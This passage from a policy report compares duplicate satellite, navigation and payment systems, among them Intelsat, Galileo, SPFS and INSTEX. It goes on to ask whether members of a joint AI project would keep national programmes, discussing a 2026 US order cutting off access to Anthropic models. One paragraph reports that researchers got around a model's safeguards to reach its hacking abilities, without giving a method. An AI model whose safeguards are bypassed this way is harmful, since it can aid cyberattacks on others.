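Schwartz calls the resulting criteria confused, because Intelsat had developed them separately for each proposal. Judging systems one at a time also made it easy to overlook their combined effect. Losing 3 per cent of its traffic would raise Intelsat's price by about 3 per cent if costs stayed the same. Five such losses, 15 per cent in total, would raise it by nearly 18 per cent (1 / 0.85 − 1). Rapid growth in demand could hide the damage for years.

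### Eutelsat

The European regional system was the most serious test of the rule, because its members included some of Intelsat's largest users. ESRO approved the satellite programme, at an estimated cost of roughly $450 million, in December 1971, seven months after negotiators had settled Intelsat's permanent terms. The telephone administrations meant to use it doubted that satellites could compete with land lines inside Europe, and their own studies suggested that the system would barely cover its costs. Russo shows that governments also wanted European firms to learn enough to compete for future Intelsat contracts. Fear of losing access to Intelsat does not seem to have been a leading motive.

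Seventeen European telecommunications administrations and companies founded Eutelsat in 1977 to operate the satellites. They planned to carry about a third of European international traffic over distances above 800 km, as well as television exchanges between broadcasters. They copied much of Intelsat's structure, with votes weighted by investment and a cap of 20 per cent for any one member.

Intelsat approved the first satellite without difficulty in April 1979, but problems began when Eutelsat wanted later satellites to offer business services such as data links and video conferences. In September 1982 Intelsat's board found that the plan might cause economic harm and proposed to approve it only until 1988. The assembly approved the plan the following month but asked for a new review of the business services by the end of that year.

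In *EUTELSAT*, Courteix (1984) regards this as an attempt to extend Intelsat's monopoly to a service it could not yet provide. A satellite lasted about ten years, and the first went up in 1983. If Eutelsat could count on only five years of business traffic instead of ten, it had to earn twice as much from that traffic each year to recover its investment, even before interest. Even a non-binding recommendation could make lenders and customers nervous.

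Intelsat's own reasoning, as Schwartz reports it, was less hostile. Its officials thought Eutelsat might develop a market that Intelsat could enter later, while the Europeans bore the risk of failure. The time limit kept open the possibility of entering later.

Nineteen of Eutelsat's 20 members were among the 75 states represented at the assembly. A finding needed two-thirds of the votes, so 26 states could have blocked it. Arab and Asian members were also planning their own systems. Courteix is surprised that the Europeans accepted the condition, but perhaps they did not mind a review whose result they could ignore. Courteix expected them to keep using Intelsat between continents and use Eutelsat within Europe, whatever Intelsat recommended.

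### Intersputnik

President John F. Kennedy invited the Soviet Union to join the American satellite programme in 1961, but it stayed out, and in 1971 it set up a rival, Intersputnik, with other socialist states. Intelsat weighted votes by telephone traffic, which would presumably have given Moscow little influence. Because the Soviet Union had no Intelsat service to lose, fear of a cutoff explains Intersputnik no better than it explains GLONASS.

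American officials had worried for years about a rival Soviet satellite system. One of them, O'Connell, expected a Soviet satellite over the Indian Ocean that could serve 90 per cent of the Soviet population as well as India, Egypt and other countries. He feared that allowing regional systems would help the Soviet Union attract those countries. But Intersputnik remained tiny compared with Intelsat. Like SPFS, Russia's alternative to SWIFT, it lacked most of the partners that a new member would want to reach. A country could use both Intelsat and Intersputnik, as Algeria did.

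### American competitors

The United States had tried to stop others from building satellite systems separate from Intelsat, but it eventually approved some of its own. Five American companies, including Orion and PanAmSat, applied in 1983 and 1984 to run private satellites linking the United States with Europe or Latin America. President Ronald Reagan decided in November 1984 that the national interest required separate systems, and the Federal Communications Commission gave conditional approval in July 1985.

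The companies responded to the harm test in several ways. Orion argued that it would lease capacity to a few large firms, so its service was not "public" and the test did not apply. The State Department's legal adviser rejected this argument because it would have allowed separate systems however much they harmed Intelsat. Another applicant, International Satellite, estimated that it would take just over 3 per cent of Intelsat's traffic over five to seven years.

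The government tried to protect Intelsat's main income by keeping the new satellites off the public telephone network. The Commission also worked out its own definition of significant harm. In its view, harm became significant only if Intelsat's expected return on capital, r, fell below the return on a risk-free investment, r₀:

r < r₀.

A disappointing return alone did not count. This made the vague treaty language exact, but the government that chose the definition wanted to approve the competitors. The United States had already said it would not be bound by a negative finding if it believed it had met its obligations in good faith.

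### What the consultation rule achieved

Article XIV(d) may have influenced members even though Intelsat approved every system they proposed. Members may have dropped plans they expected to fail, or designed their plans to pass. There is some evidence that they designed plans to pass. Supporters of regional systems had promised during the negotiations not to compete with Intelsat's routes, and the United States restricted telephone traffic explicitly to avoid significant harm to Intelsat.

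It is much harder to find a system that the rule delayed. The Europeans took more than eleven years from approving their programme to launching the first operational satellite, but Intelsat had cleared that satellite four years before it flew. The need for new technology, arguments over money and the lack of a reliable European rocket explain the wait better. Under the rule, Intelsat mostly recorded duplicates that members had already decided to build, though it limited what some of those systems carried. American control of rockets had been a stronger restraint, as Symphonie's owners discovered, but it lasted only until Europe had its own rocket.

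The duplicate systems did not drive members out either. According to Hadar, Intelsat had 121 members and fifteen satellites by 1991. Its near-monopoly lasted for more than a decade, then gave way to domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. In the 1990s it lost ordinary telephone calls between fixed points to fibre-optic cables, a loss that no consultation rule for satellites could have prevented.

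Once it faced competition, Intelsat cut prices to keep customers in rich countries. The equal-price rule required it to cut them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. The United States had also lost its Cold War reason for supporting a system that served developing countries. Forethought attributes the privatisation of Intelsat in 2001 largely to this loss of support among developed states, which by then had other ways to make calls.

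## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the six cases. For Intelsat, it shows the European regional satellites, the most ambitious system that members built for themselves. The years run from the first official approval or proposal to regular service, except that BeiDou's start when construction began in 1994 and SPFS's start with the 2014 threat.

| System | Trigger | Years to service | Cost | Use at home | Use abroad | Remaining dependence |
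|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS | Soviet military needs | 17 | $9bn, 2002–2020 | Compulsory for government; phones, with GPS | Phones, with GPS; some military access | Foreign chips |
| BeiDou | Military reliance on GPS | 18 (regional), 26 (global) | About $9bn, by a press estimate | 98% of phones, with GPS | Phones, with GPS; Pakistan's forces | Little known |
| Galileo | Autonomy and industrial policy | 22 | About $11bn, by a French forecast | Phones, with GPS; military use unclear | Billions of devices, with GPS | American rockets when European ones fail |
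| SPFS | Threat of exclusion from SWIFT | 3 | Unpublished | Compulsory for financial firms | 177 users in 2024 | Foreign banks, above all Chinese ones |
| CIPS | Wider use of the yuan | Under 4 | Unpublished | Clears yuan payments across the border | Mainly Asia | SWIFT messages; foreign demand for yuan |
| European regional satellites | Industrial policy, regional traffic | Over 11 | About $450m, as planned | Calls and television within Europe | Little | Intelsat between continents |

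Only SPFS began with an explicit threat of exclusion. Fear of American control influenced BeiDou from early on, but no well-documented threat matches its timeline.

The two payment systems each took less than four years, while every satellite system took more than eleven. So Russia could wait until 2014 to start on a messaging network and still have it running well before the exclusions of 2022. A government that ordered satellites only after someone threatened its access to GPS would probably wait more than a decade for them. To have them in time, it would have to pay for them while the danger was still hypothetical, and few finance ministries will approve billions for that reason alone. This helps explain why the motives behind the satellite systems are so mixed.

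None of the owners became fully independent, but some of their remaining dependencies could hurt them sooner than others. If a supplier refuses to supply chips or rockets, the satellites already in orbit keep working for years, whereas a Chinese bank's refusal to process a Russian payment takes effect immediately.

### Extra receivers and missing members

Duplicate navigation systems spread to billions of phones because adding another system costs the user almost nothing. They also left the shared system, GPS, as useful as before, since it works equally well however many people also use another one.

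Payment networks behave differently because each member's benefit depends on who else belongs. Suppose that 100 banks share a network on which any two of them can pay each other. That makes

100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs.

Now suppose that the controller excludes 20 of the banks, which have a network of their own. They belonged to 1,790 of those pairs, and they keep only the pairs among themselves:

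20 × 19 / 2 = 190.

Their replacement share is 190 / 1,790, or about 11 per cent, although they make up a fifth of the banks. The share of business they would keep in practice depends on which partners they need. A Belarusian bank whose customers trade mostly with Russia would keep far more than 11 per cent, and a Russian importer of German machinery would keep less.

Because a duplicate payment system needs members, whoever controls the original can also fight it by threatening its users, as the United States did with SPFS. The United States had no comparable way to stop people abroad from buying phones that receive Galileo. Intelsat was an intermediate case, because a regional satellite worked without other regions' help, but each departure left the remaining members with a larger share of Intelsat's costs.

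### A model of coercion and hedging

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, study what happens when many countries try to escape the same controller at once. One country, which they call the hegemon, controls a global financial service. Many identical countries use it alongside home services of their own. The global service works better the more firms use it anywhere in the world, while a home service improves only with use in its own country. Events then follow this order:

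1. Each government sets taxes, subsidies or restrictions on its own firms.
2. The controller makes every foreign firm an offer. The firm can accept costly demands, such as payments or political concessions, or lose the global service.
3. The firms accept or refuse, and then do business.

Let V be what a firm earns with access, V₀ what it earns without, and T the cost of the demands. The firm accepts if

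V − T ≥ V₀,

so the controller can demand at most V − V₀. This gap between having access and the outside option is the controller's power.

Suppose that ten countries use the global service and that access is worth 100 to each of them. A country that lost access would get 40 from its home service. The controller can therefore demand concessions worth 60 from each country, which leaves it with 40, the same as if it had refused.

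A government that foresees this gains nothing from raising the global service's value above 100, because the controller would take the increase. It wants to raise the home service's value above 40 instead. If it bans the global service, its firms use the home service more and so improve it, perhaps to 45, which leaves the country 5 better off. But the controller loses 60, and the global service becomes less useful to everyone else. If its value to each of the other nine countries falls to 90, the controller can demand 10 less from each.

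The other governments reason the same way. Once they have all banned the global service, each country has 45, although it could have had 100 if nobody could coerce it. The controller can no longer demand anything. The basic version of the model ends in this complete fragmentation. Clayton and colleagues use the term "fragmentation doom loop" for the process in which one country's withdrawal encourages the next.

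None of the owners in the table went nearly so far. Russia, China and the EU all kept using GPS, and CIPS was designed to read SWIFT messages. Clayton and colleagues describe total fragmentation as an extreme result, and in their more general model governments only tend towards it. Controllers have also rarely demanded everything that access was worth. Another reason, in navigation, is that using GPS doesn't make BeiDou worse, so China had no need to ban it.

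The model also helps to separate defence from ordinary industrial policy. Because a home service improves with use, a government should subsidise it even if nobody threatens to cut anything off. If ξ measures how strongly productivity rises with use, the best subsidy is a fraction

ξ / (1 + ξ)

of the price, or 20 per cent when ξ is 0.25. Clayton and colleagues treat only the restrictions on the controller's service as purely defensive. There are few of these in the six cases. Russia threatened a duty on devices that received only GPS, and it made Visa and Mastercard send domestic payments through a Russian processing centre. Most of the money went into building systems, which governments might have wanted anyway.

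The controller gains when other countries' home services are weak, and in the model it uses its demands to discourage those services. The American and European measures against SPFS's foreign users fit this description, as does the American attempt to make Intelsat's members promise not to build other satellites for international services. The sanctions were also meant to hurt Russia's war economy, and the Intelsat demand was also meant to spread the costs of a single satellite system over more users.

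A controller can do better by limiting its own demands. In the example, if it promises never to take more than 20 per cent of what access is worth, each country keeps 80 by staying, compared with 45 by leaving. The controller gets 20 from each country, 200 in all, instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that, in the basic model, promising to take a small enough share makes the controller and all the other countries better off. They suggest that a powerful country might support bodies such as the World Trade Organization for this reason, even if their rules bind only that country.

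The proof assumes that the controller will keep its word. The American decision to buy GPS satellites without the degradation feature was fairly convincing, but Europe's assurances to Iran were not, since SWIFT gave in to American pressure in 2018. A promise of restraint gives little assurance if another government can override it, and this would also apply to promises from the hosts of a joint AI project.

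### Why a small alternative can matter

Clayton and colleagues also estimate how much power a controller has in practice. Their measure is the share of profits that a country's producers would lose if the controller withdrew its services, expressed as a logarithm. For financial services alone, their formula can be written as

Power = β / (1 − β) × a / (1 − h) × ln[1 − f + f × (1 − ω)^((h − 1) / (σ − 1))].

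The important quantity is ω, the share of a country's imported financial services that the controller can withhold. The other values describe an average country in 2019 or come from earlier research:

- a = 0.05 is the share of spending that goes on financial services.
- f = 0.17 is the share of those services that the country buys abroad.
- σ = 1.78 is the elasticity of substitution between foreign suppliers, which measures how easily one can replace another.
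- h = σ / 2 = 0.89 is the elasticity between foreign and domestic suppliers.
- β = 0.8 describes how output grows as a firm uses more of everything.

With these numbers the formula becomes

Power = 1.82 × ln[0.83 + 0.17 × (1 − ω)^−0.141].

| Share the controller can withhold | Power |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.156 |
| 85% | 0.092 |
| 75% | 0.066 |
| 50% | 0.031 |
| 40% | 0.023 |

A fall from 95 to 85 per cent removes 41 per cent of the controller's financial power, about eight times as much as a fall from 50 to 40 per cent.

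A country that loses access has to rely on its remaining foreign suppliers. If it loses 95 per cent of its imported finance, they provide only the other 5 per cent, and in the model the effective price of foreign finance would be multiplied by 47. If it loses 85 per cent, they provide 15 per cent, and the price would be multiplied by 11. A power of 0.156 means a loss of about 14 per cent of profits. Profits are a fifth of national income in the model, so the country would lose about 3 per cent of its national income.

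These results depend heavily on σ. The value of 1.78 is a weighted average of estimates for banking-type services (1.6) and insurance (2.2), and such estimates are very uncertain. If σ were 3, with h still half of it, the controller's power at 95 per cent would be 0.038, a quarter as large. The fall to 85 per cent would then remove 29 per cent of that power instead of 41 per cent, so a small alternative would still matter more than its size suggests.

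The estimates also show how far the United States relies on its allies. American firms supplied 22 per cent of the average country's imported financial services in 2019, while the United States and its allies together supplied 78 per cent. By the formula, the group has six to seven times as much financial power as the United States alone. A European decision to stop cooperating would therefore reduce American financial power more than anything Russia could build would.

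Clayton and colleagues apply the idea to Russia after the annexation of Crimea. In one dataset, the share of Russia's imported financial services that came from the United States and its allies fell from about 93 to 84 per cent. Russia also imported fewer of these services overall. Together, the two changes would have roughly halved Western financial power over Russia, which may be one reason the 2022 sanctions did less harm than many expected.

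The evidence for this is weak, as Clayton and colleagues stress. Statisticians filled many gaps in the data with estimates, and the Western share barely changed in another international data set. Even if the fall was real, SPFS probably contributed little to it, because few foreign banks used the network before 2022.

The formula omits several things that mattered in the six cases. It assumes firms have had time to rearrange their business, so it doesn't describe the first weeks after a cutoff. It treats messaging, clearing, lending and insurance as one service, although a country may lack only one of them. It also leaves out frozen assets, the most costly part of the sanctions on Russia.

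The formula's most serious omission is that the remaining suppliers may also refuse to serve a country once the controller has cut it off. Large Chinese state banks mostly refused Russian business because they feared American sanctions themselves. An alternative with 10 per cent of the market offers no protection if it cuts the country off too. Clayton and colleagues expect a supplier of this size to protect a country without gaining much power over it. Russia's experience with Chinese banks is less encouraging, because a supplier has more power over a country that nobody else will serve.

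### INSTEX

All six cases in the table are systems that were built. Most states that rely on GPS or SWIFT have built no alternative to either, so the table makes duplication look like a more common response to dependence than it is. A fairer test would also include cases in which governments had a reason to build a duplicate but failed or gave up.

One such case began in May 2018, when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions. European governments wanted to preserve the agreement, under which Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for the promise of trade. But European banks would not risk their American business to handle Iranian payments. Britain, France and Germany therefore set up a company called the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX) in January 2019. Seven other European states later became shareholders.

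INSTEX was meant to settle trade by netting, so that no international bank had to take part. An Iranian counterpart, STFI, would match the payments on its side. Russian firms later used netting with China.

In May 2019 the United States ended the exemptions that had let Europe buy Iranian oil, and after that Europe sold Iran far more than it bought. Netting could not settle the difference, so Iran still needed euros for the rest. European governments never worked out how to supply those euros, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*.

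INSTEX completed its first transaction, a sale of medicine worth about €500,000, in March 2020, more than a year after it was founded. The three founders promised more transactions in the UK government's *INSTEX successfully concludes first transaction*, but none followed. INSTEX sought a French banking licence in 2021, but the plan was halted early the next year. The shareholders voted to dissolve the company on 9 March 2023.

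Iran and the European governments blamed each other for INSTEX's failure. In the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of blocking every later transaction for political reasons, despite strong demand from European exporters. An Iranian spokesman replied, in a Financial Tribune report, that the Europeans had never put money or long-term credit into INSTEX.

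The article in Bourse & Bazaar puts most of the blame on Europe. Foreign ministries at first gave the work to officials who were often very junior and knew little about trade with Iran. Colleagues in finance ministries and central banks resisted a project openly meant to weaken American sanctions. The article's author helped write the first public proposal for such a company, so may prefer to blame the execution rather than the idea. But the two explanations are compatible. Iran wanted to sell oil and had little reason to cooperate with a channel that could handle only small amounts of medicine.

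Ten prosperous governments backed INSTEX, yet it achieved less than SPFS. The Bank of Russia could start with domestic payments, where it controlled the accounts and could require banks to join. INSTEX had no such base because it was set up only for cross-border trade, and it needed Iran's cooperation as well as companies willing to antagonize the United States. Because INSTEX failed, the United States could also still count on European banks to comply with its sanctions, even when their own governments disagreed with them.

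### Britain's cancelled satellites

Britain's plan for its own navigation system failed for different reasons. The EU had excluded Britain from the secure parts of Galileo, whereas the United States had never threatened to withdraw GPS from the EU, yet only the EU built satellites. Exclusion was evidently not enough to make a state build a duplicate when it had another supplier it trusted.

Ministers gave the cost in a parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Global Navigation Satellite Systems*. Britain would have had to spend £3 billion to £5 billion over ten years, then about £200 million a year, roughly what continued membership of Galileo would have cost. With the middle estimate for construction, the first 20 years would have cost

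£4 billion + 10 × £0.2 billion = £6 billion,

or £300 million a year. The loss of all satellite navigation for a week would cost Britain £7.64 billion, according to an estimate in the UK government's *Positioning, Navigation and Timing*. If a British system could prevent the whole loss, it would be worth building at a yearly risk of

£0.3 billion / £7.64 billion = 3.9 per cent.

But most civilian users could switch to Galileo if GPS alone failed, and a jammer that blocked both would probably block British satellites too. If the new system prevented only a tenth of the loss, the risk would have to be 39 per cent a year.

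Unnamed sources in GPS World's *With new space program, UK continues march to more holistic PNT* (2020) likewise blamed the high price and small benefit.

The military need was disputed. Airbus, which had worked on Galileo, told a parliamentary committee that reliance on one foreign system must raise the risk. Mark Hilborne, an academic witness, thought there was not necessarily a gap to fill. The armed forces minister called a British system "a nice to have" and could hardly imagine the United States refusing access to GPS, according to the UK Parliament's *Defence Space*. The committee was alarmed that two years after the cancellation the government had published no replacement plan.

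Britain has since chosen a cheaper hedge. The *Government response to the House of Lords UK Engagement with Space Committee* (2026) rules out rejoining Galileo and describes a four-year programme costing £155 million, or about £39 million a year. It will fund a national timing centre, ground-based radio transmitters and equipment to detect jamming. If the programme prevented a tenth of the loss from a week's outage, it would pay for itself if the yearly risk of such an outage were about 5 per cent. It also suits the danger Britain faces better, because ground transmitters can keep working when jamming or a solar storm disrupts every satellite signal at once.

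SPFS, Russia's card system, INSTEX and the British satellites all followed a specific exclusion or the threat of one. The two Russian systems work, mostly inside Russia, while the other two do not exist. Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and a wider search would probably find more failures, because abandoned plans are harder to find than completed systems. Still, the cases suggest that a threat more often leads to a working duplicate when the state has no friendly alternative and can make its own firms use the new system.

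### Did duplicates change the controllers' conduct?

A duplicate could be worth its cost even without a cutoff if it made the controller treat other states better. The evidence for this is good where the duplicate competed directly with the shared system. Intelsat cut its prices when it faced rivals. The United States tried to talk Europe out of Galileo, then in 2004 gave Europe a right to be consulted about changes to GPS signals. It is unlikely to have granted this right if Europe had no navigation system of its own to protect.

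The early end of Selective Availability, which Lewis attributes partly to Galileo, is a more doubtful example. The timing fits, since EU governments had approved the first studies a year earlier, but the United States had also gained the ability to deny the signal by region. Both may have contributed to the decision. Records of what the president's advisers said about Galileo would help settle the question.

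Controllers have also become harsher in response to duplicates. The United States and the EU threatened foreign banks for joining SPFS, including banks that might otherwise have attracted little attention, so joining created a new risk.

Showing that a duplicate has deterred a cutoff is much harder, because success means that nothing happens. Suppose a state without a duplicate faces a 5 per cent chance of exclusion each year. Its chance of going ten years without being excluded is 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰). If a duplicate halves the yearly risk, that chance rises to 78 per cent (0.975¹⁰). Ten years without exclusion are therefore only 1.3 times as likely with deterrence as without it, and even thirty such years are only 2.2 times as likely. China's continued access to SWIFT since CIPS opened in 2015 is very weak evidence that CIPS deterred anyone.

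Counting cutoffs may also be the wrong test. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, every firm accepts the controller's offer, so no cutoff happens. When firms have a better outside option, the controller demands less of them. Governments often make such demands in private, so outsiders have little to measure.

Internal records and officials' public testimony are more informative. In the Intelsat case, the NASA chief had warned the Senate about independent European efforts, so the United States knew that a duplicate might follow when it tightened its launch policy in 1972.

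Another approach is to compare the controller's behaviour before and after the duplicate existed. Western governments considered excluding Russian banks from SWIFT in 2014, when Russia had no network of its own, and decided against it. They went ahead in 2022, when Russia's network, SPFS, was ready. This is the opposite of what we would expect if having a duplicate deterred exclusion, although the full-scale invasion of Ukraine was also a far greater provocation than the annexation of Crimea. The exceptions they made in 2022 don't suggest that SPFS deterred them either. Gazprombank kept its access because European customers needed it to pay for gas.

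China would be the most likely case of successful deterrence, since it has the most complete duplicate payment system, CIPS, and a tense relationship with the United States. But it also trades about $6 trillion of goods a year, much of it with the countries that would have to impose the exclusion, so they would have had strong reasons to hold back even without CIPS.

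## Would members of a joint AI project keep national programmes?

An AI model, like a satellite constellation, is useful to its owner even if nobody else adopts it, so a parallel national programme would not need to recruit foreign members as SPFS and CIPS did. But a model goes out of date much sooner than a satellite wears out, and a state that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep paying for new models. No joint AI project exists yet, and proposals for one differ on how much members could do outside it.

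### What the proposals allow

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a detailed plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop the AI and would ban all frontier training outside the project.

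The draft treaty attached to the plan is less strict. A member could train a model using more than 10²⁷ computing operations if the project approved and inspectors could verify that the model would not learn to automate much of AI research. Smaller models would need no permission. The project could refuse to allow a large model, whereas Intelsat could only advise its members against building a separate system. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a companion proposal to limit only the most dangerous capabilities and encourage useful ones such as forecasting, if developers can separate the two. Under either proposal, a member could maintain its engineers' skills without breaking the rules.

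In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. National and private projects would continue while the partners agreed on a pilot, ran it and expanded it. The partnership would absorb them only after that, without a ban. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, or only, to the partnership, and sell them to others once the partnership moved to the next generation. A member could therefore keep a national programme, but it would usually be about one generation of chips behind.

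In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, calls his version of a joint project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. He leaves open how much it would replace existing work and how much it would add to it. Slower and smaller projects would stay outside. He suggests that participants could build trust in small steps, with one company committing 1 per cent of its computing power, another matching it, and the first then raising its share to 3 per cent. At that point, nearly all of their capacity would still be outside the project. Brundage also warns against voting rules that would let a member with a secret project slow down the joint one to catch up.

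MacAskill and Belfield discuss a rival project without the United States, mainly as a way for allies to bargain their way into an American one. MacAskill calls his version an "Airbus for AGI", after the European aircraft maker. Belfield's would combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He calls this "very much a second-best alternative", partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for defence.

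To make this threat credible, the allies would need to build some capacity of their own, or at least buy the chips for it. The ban would then require them to give up that capacity as soon as it had gained them a place in the project. This would worsen their outside option, which, in the model of coercion described earlier, lets a controller demand more.

MacAskill tries to protect the allies in other ways. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that no country could take one. These measures would let the allies stop the United States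 from using the project alone, but they would not give an ally a working model after a split. A government that wanted to keep using advanced AI would need another source. The draft treaty makes it easier to prepare a backup source, because it gives members the right to buy frontier chips.

### The cutoff of June 2026

Allied governments have already seen the United States cut off access to AI models. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could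 not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models four days later, and according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), general access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

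The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes the workaround as unlocking the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic denies this and says that in its tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. Neither side described the order as a way to pressure allies.

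In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) argues that Europe's reaction is overblown because the White House, if it wanted to coerce its allies, could do so without ordering some of America's most profitable companies to stop selling. That is a good argument against expecting deliberate blackmail. But a hospital or bank that loses a model suffers the same harm whatever the motive, and the June order gave no notice. A joint project could face a similar order if it hired an American company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the three MacAskill names as examples.

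Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) describes how the subject then unsettled the summit of the G7, a group of large democracies. When the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, its most senior digital official asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models. Reiners writes that the official did not get even an informal promise.

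The cutoff did little lasting damage. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors, so for 19 days they lost the difference in value between the best model and the next best. V in the insurance formula is therefore small for a cutoff like this. Such a cutoff is a good reason to sign a contract with a second supplier, but to justify spending billions on a national model, a government would need to fear a longer cutoff or one that covered every American model.

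Some limits on access have outlasted the June order. In late June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic offered Fable 5.1 to everyone but Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 in the same way before the order, so the government may not have required this. Still, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) concludes that the United States now has, in practice, a licensing system for AI models, in which officials decide which ones the public may use. If MacCarthy is right, allies will keep facing such decisions, most often over the models with the greatest military value.

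### Britain and the atomic bomb

The closest precedent for a member losing access to a joint project is Britain's part in developing the atomic bomb. In 1941 British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, which helped persuade the United States to take the idea seriously. The American effort soon overtook the British one, and in early 1943 American officials restricted what they shared. The two governments restored cooperation that August with the Quebec Agreement, and about two dozen scientists from the British mission went to work at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb.

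In September 1944 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt privately agreed to continue nuclear cooperation after the war. Roosevelt died the following April, and few members of Congress knew of the agreement when they passed the McMahon Act of 1946, which banned sharing information about nuclear weapons with any foreign country. Belfield notes that Canada, which had also taken part, lost access too.

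A small group of ministers secretly authorised a British bomb in January 1947. Britain tested it off Australia on 3 October 1952, just over six years after the act became law. William Penney, who led the work, had been at Los Alamos.

The McMahon Act was only part of the reason Britain decided to build its own bomb. The government had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, eight months before the act, and its military chiefs wanted a bomb because they expected other powers to get one. Prestige also mattered, and Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, reportedly insisted on having a bomb with a British flag on it. If the Americans had kept sharing, Britain might have built its weapons faster and more cheaply, or stationed part of the programme in North America, but it would probably still have wanted some weapons under its own control.

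Britain's duplicate programme also helped it regain access to American nuclear work. In 1958 Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally, but only one that had already made substantial progress of its own. Britain qualified, having tested a hydrogen bomb the year before, and the two countries signed an agreement that July. The British bomb was not the only cause, because the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had made the Americans more interested in allied science. But Canada, which had chosen not to build a bomb, did not get the same access. Britain later bought American missiles to carry its warheads and still uses them, so it became partly dependent on the United States again, but on better terms.

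A member of an AI project could reasonably conclude from Britain's experience that a programme of its own is more secure than a written promise of access, and may even be necessary for good treatment later. But a modest number of bombs, even old ones, can deter a much stronger enemy, while a model several years behind may be of little use against the latest one. British scientists also came home knowing a great deal about how to build a bomb. Brundage suggests dividing an AI project's technical secrets among separate teams so that nobody who leaves can take them all, and Belfield would put the computers in the United States under American guard. Under these arrangements, a departing member might leave knowing much less than Britain did.

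### Military needs

Armed forces would want AI of their own even if every government trusted the project. Brundage defines his project as civilian and says military use is one of the questions he is least sure about. If the project refused military work, members would do it elsewhere, as Intelsat's treaty allowed its members to do. If it accepted the work, members would have to show their partners what they were using the system for.

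This is a greater problem for AI than for satellite navigation, because whoever runs an AI model can usually see what users ask it. Anthropic, for example, required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect misuse. A defence ministry would be reluctant to send its war plans to computers that foreign officials can inspect.

A joint project could give each member a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to run on its own computers. Belfield considers letting licensed companies or public agencies in each country hold such copies. A member with its own copy could keep its questions private and, if cut off from the project, would lose only later versions of the model. This would remove two of the main reasons for a parallel programme. But each copy is another target for thieves. MacAskill gives more importance to that risk,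 and to the risk of one member seizing control, so under his plan no member would hold a complete copy.

Belfield's main model for his partnership is the F-35, an American-led fighter programme whose partners get technology and early deliveries partly in proportion to what they pay. Britain and Italy are partners, but they are now developing another fighter with Japan because they still want to keep their industries in work and to have an aircraft they can modify without asking the United States.

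### Capacity kept for ordinary use

A government could also preserve the ability to train frontier models without a dedicated programme. Chips that run existing models for customers can also train new ones, and engineers who adapt models for hospitals or banks learn much of what they would need to build a frontier model. A ban on frontier training would leave these chips and engineers in place.

The threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty gives a sense of scale. Suppose that a country has a data centre with 100,000 H100s, Nvidia chips of a type introduced in 2022, and that each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its advertised maximum. Training a model with 10²⁷ operations would then take

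10²⁷ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days. Belfield's estimates put the cost of such a centre at $1 billion to $10 billion. A rich country might well build it for ordinary business, and the extra cost of the hedge would be small: faster connections between the chips, some training data and a team that knows how to use them.

But the hedge would lose value quickly. Belfield expected the largest training runs to reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations around 2030, and the same data centre would need nearly 160 years to complete one. The real gap would be smaller, because better methods reduce the operations needed for a given level of ability. Even so, a member could not keep its chips in reserve for ten years and expect them to be useful.

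### The cost of staying near the frontier

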